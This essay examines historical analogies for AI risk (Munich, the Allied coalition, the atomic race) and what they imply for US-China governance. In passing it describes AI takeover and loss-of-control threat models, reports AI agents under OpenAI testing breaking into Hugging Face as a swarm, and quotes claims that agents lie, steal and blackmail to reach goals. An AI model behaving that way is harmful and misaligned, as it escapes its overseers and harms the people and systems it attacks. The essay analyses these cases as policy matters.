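# Historical Analogies for AI Risk and What They Imply for Global Governance

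## What a historical analogy does in an argument about AI risk

Scientists, officials and executives often base their arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on comparisons with the past. They liken AI to nuclear weapons or pandemics, or the present moment to the fight against Nazi Germany or the Cold War, and use the comparison to judge how large the danger is and what governments should do. The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement from 30 May 2023, in which a group of AI researchers and company executives declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind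 and Anthropic. AI professors at Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

The signatories ranked a problem but gave no probability, date, remedy or account of how AI would kill anyone. Whoever wrote the press release's headline went further and described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that nobody had signed. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a longer preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion.

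Pandemics and nuclear war are also an odd pair, because governments guard against them so differently. They watch for outbreaks and stockpile vaccines, but they rely on treaties, hotlines and the threat of retaliation to prevent nuclear war. Anyone who wants policy advice from comparing AI to both has to supply it themselves. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, did so on the day the comparison was published. He took from COVID-19 the lesson that the public notices a danger too late, so it makes sense to set up institutions early. He drew a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear age, saying that the world "has successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI deserves the same effort. A historian might object that deterrence and luck also contributed to that success.

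An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who fear such an outcome from AI usually expect it to involve superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer stop or correct them. Most proposals for preventing this concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, on the assumption that superintelligence would come from work on these models.

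### How a past case lends its lesson

A historical analogy is an argument that because a present case resembles a past one in some respect, it will or should resemble it in another. The past event or technology is called the source case. According to research summarised in *Analogy in the Natural Sciences*, a person drawing an analogy retrieves a source case, maps its parts onto the parts of the new situation, and transfers information from the old case to the new one. Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves are similar. The fact that software is not a metal therefore does not refute a comparison between AI and uranium.

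The most familiar example in foreign policy is Munich. In September 1938 Britain and France agreed to let Hitler annex the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, in the hope of peace. Within six months his troops were in Prague, and within a year he had invaded Poland. The analogy is easy to apply to a later crisis in which a dictator makes a demand and a democracy is tempted to give way. Speakers use it to argue that concessions lead to a larger war. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) recounts how Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, applied it to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. Supporters of the invasion of Iraq applied it to Saddam Hussein in 2003. In The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), critics of a proposal that Ukraine give up territory to Russia invoke it.

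### Munich and Korea in the Vietnam debate

In July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to add about 100,000 American troops to the 75,000 committed to South Vietnam. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) reconstructed that year's decisions from interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, and concluded that three analogies can account for what the Americans chose: Munich, the Korean War, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong argues that decision makers use analogies to think, contrary to the suspicion that politicians decide first and look for history afterwards. Analogies help them define the situation, assess the stakes, find a remedy, predict whether it will succeed, judge whether it is morally right, and see its dangers.

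Most of these tasks appear in the papers of that month. In the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* for a White House discussion on 21 July, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, told the president that the threat of a third world war was greater if America stayed out, and saw a "similarity to our indolence at Munich". He thus set the stakes and implied the remedy. A week later Johnson made the case in public. In *Why We are in Viet-Nam* (1965), his statement to a news conference on 28 July, he defined the fighting as a war guided by North Vietnam and spurred on by Communist China, although he granted that some South Vietnamese with real grievances had joined in. He said that "we learned from Hitler at Munich" that success feeds an aggressor's appetite. He also gave a moral reason, which was that three presidents had promised to defend South Vietnam.

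George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked whether the Viet Cong would avoid open battle, as they had with the French. He also brought a chart comparing casualties in Korea with American public opinion. He warned that as casualties in Vietnam rose, the pressure to strike at the heart of North Vietnam would become very great, and he saw a serious danger that China would enter the war.

Both sides of the debate over escalation in Vietnam used Korea as an analogy. Ball described it as a "galling" war that had lost the government public support. Johnson listed it with the two world wars as a time when Americans had learned that "weakness does not bring peace". The lesson depended on whether the speaker was thinking of the invasion that American troops had halted or of the toll of halting it. An essay on AI metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation simplifies this record by describing a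 dispute between people who saw Munich and wanted to escalate and people who saw Korea and wanted to keep out of a quagmire.

Khong's list also helps readers quickly find what an argument about AI leaves out. When Hendrycks used nuclear war as an analogy in 2023, he defined the situation (a threat to human existence), named a remedy (global action) and gave a reason to expect success (the world has done this before). He did not warn about the dangers of the remedy, though a state might cheat on a global AI agreement, or whoever enforced it might abuse that power.

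Mumford accepts the six tasks and adds a seventh, supplying an ideological rationale. He argues that since the attacks of 11 September 2001, politicians have increasingly picked analogies to fit a worldview they already held, as when President George W. Bush called terrorists the heirs of fascism. If he is right, a speaker's fondness for a comparison is poor evidence that it persuaded the speaker. Experiments are needed to test whether it persuades an audience.

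### When a comparison holds

The historian Ernest May complained that policymakers tend to seize on the first analogy that comes to mind without asking how it might mislead them. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt worked out a routine to slow them down. War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* says that officials first write down what they know about the current situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When analogies come up, as they always do, the officials list how each one resembles the situation and how it differs, and May asked for at least three points of difference and similarity. In an outline of the method from NASA's history programme, staff likewise define the problem and the decision makers' objectives before they try out any analogy.

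The routine would have helped in 1965, but only up to a point. On 21 July Johnson asked whether pulling out of Vietnam would be like pulling out of Korea. One of the two Bundy brothers (the notes give only the surname) replied that the cases were not analogous, since Korea had a status quo and Vietnam would not. A week later Johnson himself told the country that this was "a different kind of war", without marching armies. He had noticed the difference but set it aside, saying it must not mask the fact that this was really war. He did not ask, at least in public, whether it had been possible to hold South Korea because the enemy there had a front line.

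Philosophers of science have a stricter demand that addresses this failure. *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, Paul Bartha's dissertation, starts from a principle of the philosopher Mary Hesse. An analogical argument is legitimate only if the features the two cases share are causally related, in the source case, to the further feature being inferred, and there is no compelling reason to deny that this relation holds in the new case. Even a striking resemblance doesn't support the argument if it had nothing to do with the outcome. Robert Jervis, a scholar of international politics whom Mumford quotes, thought decision makers were prone to this mistake: "People pay more attention to what has happened than to why it happened."

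Concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938 failed because he wanted far more than the Sudetenland and because each success left him stronger. That he was a dictator mattered less. The lesson therefore applies to opponents who have open-ended aims and grow stronger with each concession, and some dictatorships do not fit that description. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, President Kennedy, who had been reading about the slide into war in 1914, secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the crisis ended.

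In 1965 Johnson claimed that the communist powers in Asia were opponents like Hitler, and that after a surrender they would renew the battle in one country and then another. Later events tested this prediction. When South Vietnam fell in 1975, communists also took power in Cambodia and Laos. But Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not follow, and by 1979 Vietnam had fought both communist Cambodia and communist China. Defenders of the war reply that ten years of American fighting gave neighbouring countries time, which is hard to rule out.

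Every user of an analogy takes on commitments of this sort, usually without noticing. The Strategist gives the example of Ukraine: to apply Munich there is to hold, among much else, that it makes no difference that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. That view may be defensible, but somebody has to defend it. The same duty falls on people who compare AI with a past danger, and the demands of the historians and the philosophers come down to five questions for them:

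1. What exactly do the two cases share?
2. Did the shared feature produce the outcome in the source case, or was it only present?
3. Does AI have that feature?
4. Which difference between the cases would reverse the lesson?
5. Which other past cases had the feature and ended differently?

Much of the dispute over analogies for AI is about whether AI has the feature the analogy relies on. Hitler's army was visible in 1938, but an unstoppable superintelligence is still a forecast. A critic can accept the whole historical account and reject the comparison for that reason alone.

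Good answers to all five questions would still justify only a modest conclusion. Charles Darwin argued by analogy from selection by breeders to selection in nature. In a letter cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, he wrote that the analogy, together with what he knew of the struggle for existence, made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". He then asked whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. Some scholars dispute this reading of Darwin, but the standard it describes is sensible. An analogy can make a danger worth investigating, though the evidence that the danger is real has to come from studying AI itself.

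### Fifty-five analogies, and the few that matter for governance

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, from brains, aliens and stage tricks to slaves, judges and pollutants, and noted which policy questions each one highlights. The choice of analogy affects which policies officials consider. Officials who think of AI as a product will turn to product safety rules. Those who class it with nuclear weapons, as a critical strategic asset, will worry about proliferation and races between states. Those who see it as a general-purpose technology (one used across most of the economy), like electricity, will ask how it affects jobs and inequality.

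Maas writes that in some sense an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems fair for most of his list, since nobody could refute the description of AI as a mirror to humanity. It is less fair for historical analogies, because they contain a claim about why something happened and usually a prediction that it will happen again, and either can be false. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Wolfgang Pietsch separates predictive from conceptual analogical reasoning. The five questions are meant for the predictive kind.

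Very few of the 55 analogies in Maas's table refer to a past event. But arguments about global governance rely mostly on three episodes from the mid-twentieth century: the alliance against Nazi Germany, the race to build an atomic bomb before Hitler did, and the Cold War, including the nuclear agreements rivals made during it. People who doubt that AI needs exceptional treatment usually reply by citing electricity and the Industrial Revolution. The wartime alliance is missing from Maas's table, probably because he was cataloguing comparisons for the technology. Someone who invokes 1941 is comparing the politics, and asking whether today's rivals face a common enemy as Churchill and Stalin did.

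These episodes are influential partly because they are familiar. Jervis found that leaders draw on their own experience, the events that formed their generation and the last war, and Mumford adds events that everybody knows by reputation. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is far less well known than Hitler or Hiroshima, so it comes up less often, whatever its merits as a precedent.

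People use such comparisons in three ways and easily shift from one to another. One use is to measure the danger, as the headline writer did in 2023. This works only if AI could cause harm on the scale of the case it is compared to. History offers limited evidence here, because humanity has survived every past catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are evidence that people will build something able to kill hundreds of millions, but not that a machine could escape human control. The argument for that has to rest on how AI systems behave.

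People also use historical analogies to argue how soon governments must act and which other disputes they should set aside to do so. The size of a threat does not determine how urgent it is. A large enough asteroid could end civilisation, but no government is on a war footing against asteroids, because astronomers see none on its way. Anyone who compares AI risk to the 1940s therefore needs to show that the threat is similarly close or already under way.

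The last use of an analogy is to choose an institution. Proposals for a world body on AI tend to name an existing one as the model, and Maas points out that each model implies a comparison. People who ask for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, assume that AI also depends on something inspectors can find and count. Those who prefer the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assume that governments mainly lack an agreed account of the science, and those who prefer CERN, the European physics laboratory, assume that they mainly lack a shared place to do research. The same thing happens in domestic policy. The Rockefeller Foundation essay contrasts calls for "an FDA for AI" (after the American drug regulator), which would require government approval of AI applications, with calls for an AI version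 of the film industry's trade association, which would leave the industry to regulate itself.

A person can consistently believe that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war and that an agency on the nuclear model would be useless against it. The danger depends on what AI could do to people, but the agency would be useful only if inspectors had something to inspect.

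## The wartime alliance against Nazi Germany as a model for cooperation on AI

Rival governments need a reason to cooperate on AI before they can argue about which institution should control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, looks for that reason in the Second World War. Its Technical Governance Team has drafted an international agreement to halt the advance of AI until people know how to build superintelligence safely, and expects the United States and China to lead it. People often ask the team why states would accept such a demanding agreement with their rivals. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers that ideological rivalry will seem a luxury to anyone who considers superintelligence at least as serious a threat as the Nazis.

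Winston Churchill had opposed communism since the Russian Revolution, yet on the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, he told the British that "the Russian danger is therefore our danger". MIRI thinks the United States and China ought to reason the same way about an AI that could take control of the future from both of them.

### MIRI's case

A defensive coalition is an alliance, often between rivals, that states form to defeat an urgent common threat. MIRI lists seven. Athens and Sparta, rivals for the leadership of Greece, fought together against Persia in 481–479 BC. Venice and Spain joined forces against the Ottoman Empire in the 1570s, Britain and France against Russia in the Crimean War, and Russia and Japan against Germany in 1914, nine years after their own war. The list also includes the Allies of the Second World War and, from the same period, the Second United Front,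 in which China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. The most recent case is the campaign against the Islamic State from 2014, which put the United States and Iran on the same side in Iraq.

MIRI also claims that coalitions can deal with threats that deterrence can't. NATO exists to deter an attack, whereas the Allies set out to defeat an enemy. MIRI imagines a world in which either America or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In this scenario, some companies and governments still believe that the winner of the race will gain unlimited wealth and power. MIRI argues that no threat will deter people who believe this, so everyone else has to make it impossible for them to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

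A halt on AI would be expensive, but MIRI expects it to cost far less than the war, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40 per cent of annual GDP. MIRI also approves of how the Allies planned for peace while they were still fighting, designing a post-war financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944. A halt would likewise be temporary, and its members would use the time to study the problems of superintelligence so that they could eventually lift it.

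In the essay, MIRI admits that the analogy is imperfect. A critic could say that the threat is not clear, not external, or not something anyone can defeat. MIRI replies that the threat will become clearer, and hopes this will happen in time. On whether the threat is external, it asks readers to picture "a country of geniuses in a data center", as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei puts it, as a hostile foreign power that a coalition could defeat.

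### Most of the Allies joined late

The treaty MIRI wants would have to take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence, so it matters whether the partners in past coalitions joined before or after the enemy attacked them.

| Partner | When it joined | Had the enemy already attacked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3 September 1939, two days after Germany invaded Poland | No |
| China's Nationalists and Communists | Truce from December 1936, formal front in September 1937 | Yes. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and began a full invasion in July 1937 |
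| Soviet Union | 22 June 1941, with a British alliance on 12 July | Yes, on 22 June |
| United States | 8 December 1941 against Japan, 11 December against Germany | Yes. Japan attacked on 7 December, and Germany declared war first |

Of the three main Allies, only Britain went to war without an attack on its own territory or forces. Even Britain had not fought when Hitler took Austria and then Czechoslovakia, and it declared war in September 1939 because it had promised in March to defend Poland.

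The Soviet Union fits MIRI's analogy least well. In the summer of 1939, British and French negotiators were in Moscow discussing the very alliance on which the analogy is based. The talks failed, partly because Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory. On 23 August the Soviet Union instead signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. Soviet troops invaded Poland from the east on 17 September, and for the next 21 months Soviet trains carried grain and oil to Germany. MIRI's list includes the Soviet Union among the Allies of 1939 to 1945 without mentioning this period.

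Long before Germany invaded, Stalin had enough information about Hitler to justify cooperating with Britain. *Mein Kampf*, published in the 1920s, set out a plan to take land in Russia, and in the spring of 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of an invasion. He thought he could gain territory and time by dealing with Germany, and he changed course only when German troops crossed the border. Churchill's change of heart was quick, as MIRI says, but by then Britain had been fighting for almost two years and badly needed a large ally.

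The United States did more before it entered the war. In March 1941 Congress approved Lend-Lease, the programme of military supplies to Britain and later to the Soviet Union, and by the autumn American warships were exchanging fire with German submarines. Yet in August the House of Representatives had passed an extension of conscripts' army service by only one vote. After Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt asked Congress to declare war only on Japan. Three days later, Hitler declared war on the United States.

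The delay was longer in China. For five years after the loss of Manchuria, the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, gave priority to destroying the Communists. He stopped in December 1936, after one of his generals kidnapped him to make him fight Japan. The Nationalists and Communists then formed a united front, but it worked poorly. In January 1941, with Japan still occupying much of the country, Nationalist troops surrounded part of the Communist New Fourth Army and killed or captured thousands of men. Full civil war resumed in 1946. MIRI calls the alliance "brief and uneasy", which is fair.

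The larger alliance didn't outlast the war by much either. In May 1945, the month of Germany's surrender, Churchill had his staff study a surprise attack on Soviet forces in Europe. Three years later, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Bretton Woods is also a less encouraging example than MIRI suggests, because the Soviet delegates signed the agreement in 1944 but their government then refused to ratify it. Postwar planning succeeded among the countries that stayed allies. MIRI estimates that an AI halt might have to last decades. The two leading members of that halt would be rivals throughout.

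The older cases on the list vary in quality. Britain and France in 1854 were old enemies, but Russia didn't threaten either with destruction. Venice joined Spain in 1571, after the Ottomans had landed on Venetian Cyprus, and made a separate peace two years later. The Greek alliance of 481 BC is the best for MIRI's purposes. Persia had already invaded in 490, but the Greek cities formed their league while Xerxes was still assembling his army in Asia, and Athens and Sparta stayed in it. Many other cities stayed neutral or sided with Persia.

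A fair test would also count the coalitions that states needed but failed to form. MIRI lists none, though Europe between 1933 and 1939 is the obvious example. Political scientists say that a state passes the buck when it leaves others to resist an aggressor, as Stalin hoped to do while Germany fought France and Britain. In *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, Christensen and Snyder examined the problem of predicting who will ally with whom in a world of several great powers. The leading theory of the time explained why balances of power keep recurring but was hard to apply to particular alliances. The claim that a great enough threat will produce a coalition has the same problem. It may well be true eventually, but for AI it matters which states act and when.

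The journalist Thomas Friedman prefers a different precedent for America and China. In a New York Times column that appeared in the Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), he recalls Richard Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong, which led to a tacit alliance against the Soviet Union. This is a closer analogy than the alliance of 1941 because it joined America and China against a country that had not gone to war with either, although Soviet and Chinese troops had killed one another in border clashes in 1969. But Nixon and Mao gave up little they valued, and each gained help against a state he already regarded as an enemy. Friedman's common foe also differs from MIRI's. He worries about criminals and small groups using AI to attack infrastructure, and governments can agree to stop them while still racing each other.

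### What the war's cost can measure

The figure of 40 per cent of GDP is roughly right, though federal budget tables put the peak of American defence spending slightly lower, in the high thirties. But the United States spent that much only after it had been attacked. In 1940, when France had been defeated and Britain was being bombed, it spent less than 2 per cent of GDP on defence. That earlier figure is a better guide to what a democracy will spend on a threat that is only forecast, even when the forecast is supported by a war reported in the newspapers.

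In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) use the war in the same way as MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded and of which Soares is president. They write that the Allies mobilised some 60 to 80 million people and deployed 600,000 aircraft and 200,000 tanks, at a cost of about $341 billion at the time, or $6 trillion today. They argue that stopping AI would cost less than 1 per cent as much, and that anyone who thinks it too difficult is claiming that countries could never care about it even 1 per cent as much as they cared about the war. Reference works usually give $341 billion as the cost to the United States alone, so the Allied total was higher, which if anything helps their argument.

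One per cent of $6 trillion is $60 billion, which might well pay for inspectors, monitoring equipment and intelligence work. But most of the cost of a halt would be the loss of income that people expected from better AI, and the size of that loss depends on what one believes about AI. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, notes that American financial markets are massively invested in a few technology companies and the leap forward they promise, and expects a crash if the leap never comes. A treaty that forbade the leap could also cause a crash. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody can profit from a machine that kills everyone. The disagreement then returns to how dangerous AI is, which a comparison with the cost of the war can't settle.

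Wartime mobilisation also curtailed civil liberties. The American government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that fear of superintelligence could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that when such fears fade, people wonder how they let themselves become so frightened. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this and call any new authority of this kind morally hazardous and open to abuse, "as was also true about World War II". They would accept the hazard because they see no other way for humanity to survive. The risk of abuse counts for much more to someone who puts the danger from superintelligence at 5 per cent.

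### Walt's theory of threats, applied to AI

Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory offers one explanation for why so many states ended up on the same side against Germany. In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Walt argued that states form alliances in response to threats, whereas an older view held that they combine against whoever is most powerful. In his theory, how threatening a state is depends on its power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. According to Walt, most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union, because they did not expect the United States to invade them.

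Walt was writing about states, but his four factors are a reasonable way to test MIRI's argument because it depends on governments reacting to AI roughly as they would to a threatening state.

**Power.** Walt counts population, industry and wealth as sources of power. AI systems have little power by this measure now, since they have no territory and run on chips and electricity that belong to companies governments can regulate. But in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best humans at almost everything. Christiano co-invented a standard method of training AI on human feedback and led safety work at the US government's AI agency. If he is right, AI resembles the rising power in Walt's warning that states risk their survival if they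 fail to curb "a potential hegemon before it becomes too strong".

America was slower to enter the war because Germany was an ocean away. AI is not distant in this way, because it already runs in offices, banks and armed forces. In the scenario that worries MIRI, no country could stay out of the conflict, which should discourage governments from leaving the problem to others. Garton Ash doubts that smaller disasters would have this effect, because the first of them will not hit all countries and companies equally.

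The evidence on offensive capability has changed most. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing formed a coordinated swarm and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would. He also discusses advantages that AI systems might have over humanity in hacking, persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons, though there is little evidence so far for any of these except hacking.

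**Intent.** Hitler had published his aims, and by 1939 he had broken enough promises that few people doubted them. But according to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, the July attack differed from a takeover in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to seize full control. Most people know AI as a product that answers their questions politely. Under Walt's theory, states tend not to unite against a power that seems to mean them no harm, however strong it is, so the theory predicts a weak response to AI, even from governments that understand how capable it is becoming.

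The same theory predicts a strong response to a rival's AI. China has weapons, territorial claims and a government that American officials already distrust, and America looks no less threatening to Chinese officials. A commenter on a forum copy of MIRI's *The Coalition* saw this as a second route to a coalition. The commenter argued that even an AI that obeyed its owners would be terrifying in an opponent's hands, so states have reason to prevent its spread whether or not they believe AI could escape human control. The commenter added that fighting each other to prevent its development would be very risky, and hoped that America and China would at least keep it from everyone further behind. The two countries would then form a cartel, but they could keep racing each other.

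Walt also describes bandwagoning, in which states join the threatening power. Weak states do this when they see no better way to be safe, and it means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". A government that hands more and more of its defence to AI because its rivals are doing so is in a similar position, though few people in that government would say they were siding with AI.

### An enemy that each partner is building

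The most basic objection to the wartime comparison is that AI is, in Garton Ash's words, a "danger we have ourselves created". He also likens AI agents to the agents of a ruthless foreign power, because they will steal, lie and blackmail to reach their assigned goals. This is close to MIRI's image of a country of geniuses. But a practical difference remains, since Britain and America did not control the German army, whereas the companies building frontier AI are mostly American and Chinese, and their governments could order them to stop.

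An AI halt would be easier than the war in one way, because nobody would have to fight, but it would be much harder to know whether a partner was doing its share. Churchill did not need inspectors to tell him that the Red Army was fighting, because he could see where the German divisions were. The Allies feared a separate peace, which would have become obvious at the front within days. A partner in an AI halt would betray the others by training a model in secret, and they might see no sign of it until the model was finished. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, makes verification a key part of the halt because the parties do not trust one another.

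Proponents have a better answer to the objection about intent. *Book Review*, a sympathetic review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cautions against dwelling on whether an AI "tries to kill us". It argues that "intent is largely irrelevant" because human deaths would be a side effect of whatever the AI was trying to do. This holds up as an account of the danger, since a flood can drown a city without a motive, but it considerably weakens the political analogy with the wartime alliance. Floods have seldom united rivals for long, whereas the Allies stayed together partly because Hitler's intentions left them no tolerable alternative.

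MIRI doesn't need every partner to be sure of the danger, however, only doubtful enough to pause. One person in that position is Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. His endorsement of If Anyone Builds It appears on the book's companion website, on the page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He is sceptical that AI is on course to cause human extinction, but thinks his scepticism may be a failure of imagination and favours prudent steps against the worst case. It is unclear whether such doubts would persuade a government to give up a lead.

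The hardest objection to answer is that each partner hopes to own the AI it is supposed to fear. An essay in Lawfare says that the winner of the race might gain unassailable military dominance and that coming second could mean annihilation, but concludes that both countries would probably be better off calling off the race. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* gives the proponents' reply that people who expect a country to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. It argues that leaders who understood the threat would see "a race to suicide" and would want to help enforce the treaty.

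The proponents are right that belief in the danger changes the decision, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a leader puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at *p*, values winning at *W* and counts extinction as a loss of *C*. If the rival has stopped, carrying on is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pC*. At a 5 per cent risk, the leader carries on unless extinction seems more than 19 times as bad as victory is good. At 95 per cent, the leader carries on only if victory seems more than 19 times as good as extinction is bad, which few people believe.

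But if the rival has not stopped, stopping alone may save nobody, because the rival's machine would be just as deadly, and if it proved controllable, the rival would have it. A second racer may make both sides more careless, which is some reason to stop, but a weak one for a leader who thinks death is almost certain anyway. So even a frightened leader may keep going until he can see that the other side has quit. Andreas Kluth writes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that America and China must each assume the other could cheat, so racing may look safer to both. MIRI's coalition therefore requires more than leaders who understand the threat, though it does require that.

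Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler is a useful precedent. He knew that Hitler was dangerous but expected the deal to bring him half of Poland and a few years of peace. Proponents of the analogy could reply that he would have chosen differently if he had been certain of dying. That may be true, but leaders rarely have that certainty, and those most eager to win are the least likely to feel it.

*If Anyone Builds It* says that the coalition should warn countries that refuse to join that its members would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who disagreed "probably wouldn't want to try their luck". This approach relies on deterrence, which MIRI's essay says cannot work on people who believe superintelligence is a prize to be won. The two positions are consistent only if the coalition is also ready to destroy data centres when deterrence fails, and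 Yudkowsky and Soares openly say that it should be. They call the treaty powers "the Allies" and would have them use sabotage or conventional air strikes even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation, which takes the comparison with the war more literally than most supporters of a treaty would like.

### What leaders were saying in 2026

American and Chinese leaders talked to each other more about the danger of AI in 2026, but they did not behave like wartime allies. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold what the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue. In November President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent also said the agreement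 would not affect the competition for supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the Shenzhen agreement appeared in no written statement, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is slightly more favorable to cooperation, with Xi urging the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement resembles one from November 2024 on keeping humans in charge of the use of nuclear weapons, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites as a case of rivals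 acting together to reduce a risk. Both agreements show that rivals can cooperate to some extent without first being attacked, but they required little sacrifice, since neither government wanted a machine to start a war.

When the Trump administration invokes wartime mobilisation, it treats the war as a model for developing AI faster than a rival, rather than for uniting against a common enemy. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports an executive order that compares the task in AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins".

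Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a "national emergency". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he then compared it to everyday hazards, saying that there would be an uproar over a toy that injured children and that health departments shut restaurants that make their customers ill. In The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*, he allows that AI might turn out well without new laws and says he "would rather be safe than sorry". These comparisons are easier to accept than the wartime one, because a health inspector can close a kitchen on suspicion and the audience doesn't have to believe that the threat resembles Nazi Germany.

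### How urgent, and what to do first

The Soviet Union and the United States both entered the war against Germany late, in 1941, and still won. The Soviet Union lost millions of soldiers and a vast territory in the first months but recovered, and the United States, protected by two oceans, had several years to build its forces. People who fear superintelligence expect no such second chance. Once a rogue superintelligence exists, according to *Will there be warning shots?* from If Anyone Builds It, "humanity has essentially already lost". On that view, the war is a warning, because governments that respond to AI as Stalin and Roosevelt responded to Hitler will respond too late.

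The comparison also understates the feared danger, because human extinction would leave no survivors, even in neutral countries. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of the war and survived it, and even a German victory would have left many people alive to resist or outlast the regime.

For anyone not already convinced, though, the comparison overstates what people know, because superintelligence is still a forecast. MIRI's argument assumes that superintelligence is as serious a threat as the Nazis were, and the history of the war isn't evidence for that.

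The more useful precedents are the steps governments took before they had to fight. By March 1941 Lend-Lease was law, and British and American staff officers had agreed that the Allies would defeat Germany first if America entered the war. Neither step required Congress to believe that war was certain. Thomas Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, looks for precedents outside war, in agreements on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. He thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two powers to negotiate, and supports a light framework of common definitions, minimum safeguards and collective responses.

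Yudkowsky and Soares want far more than that, but they ask politicians who do not share their fears only to require that the chips used to train advanced AI be kept in large centres where inspectors could later monitor them. A halt would then remain possible if those politicians changed their minds.

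## The race against a totalitarian enemy as a reason to build AI first

MIRI draws on the Second World War to argue that America and China should work together, but the best-known argument for getting ahead of China comes from the same war. In 1939, refugee physicists feared that Hitler would build an atomic bomb, and they urged the United States to find out whether it could build one first. People who apply their reasoning to AI expect that somebody will build superintelligence regardless. They would rather a democracy built it than a totalitarian state, which tries to control all of public and private life and tolerates no opposition.

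### The letter to Roosevelt

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. The following summer Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, drafted a warning to President Roosevelt and took it to Albert Einstein, whose signature would get it read. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) told the president that a chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certain, and that it might conceivably lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". One such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He mentioned two signs of German interest: Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

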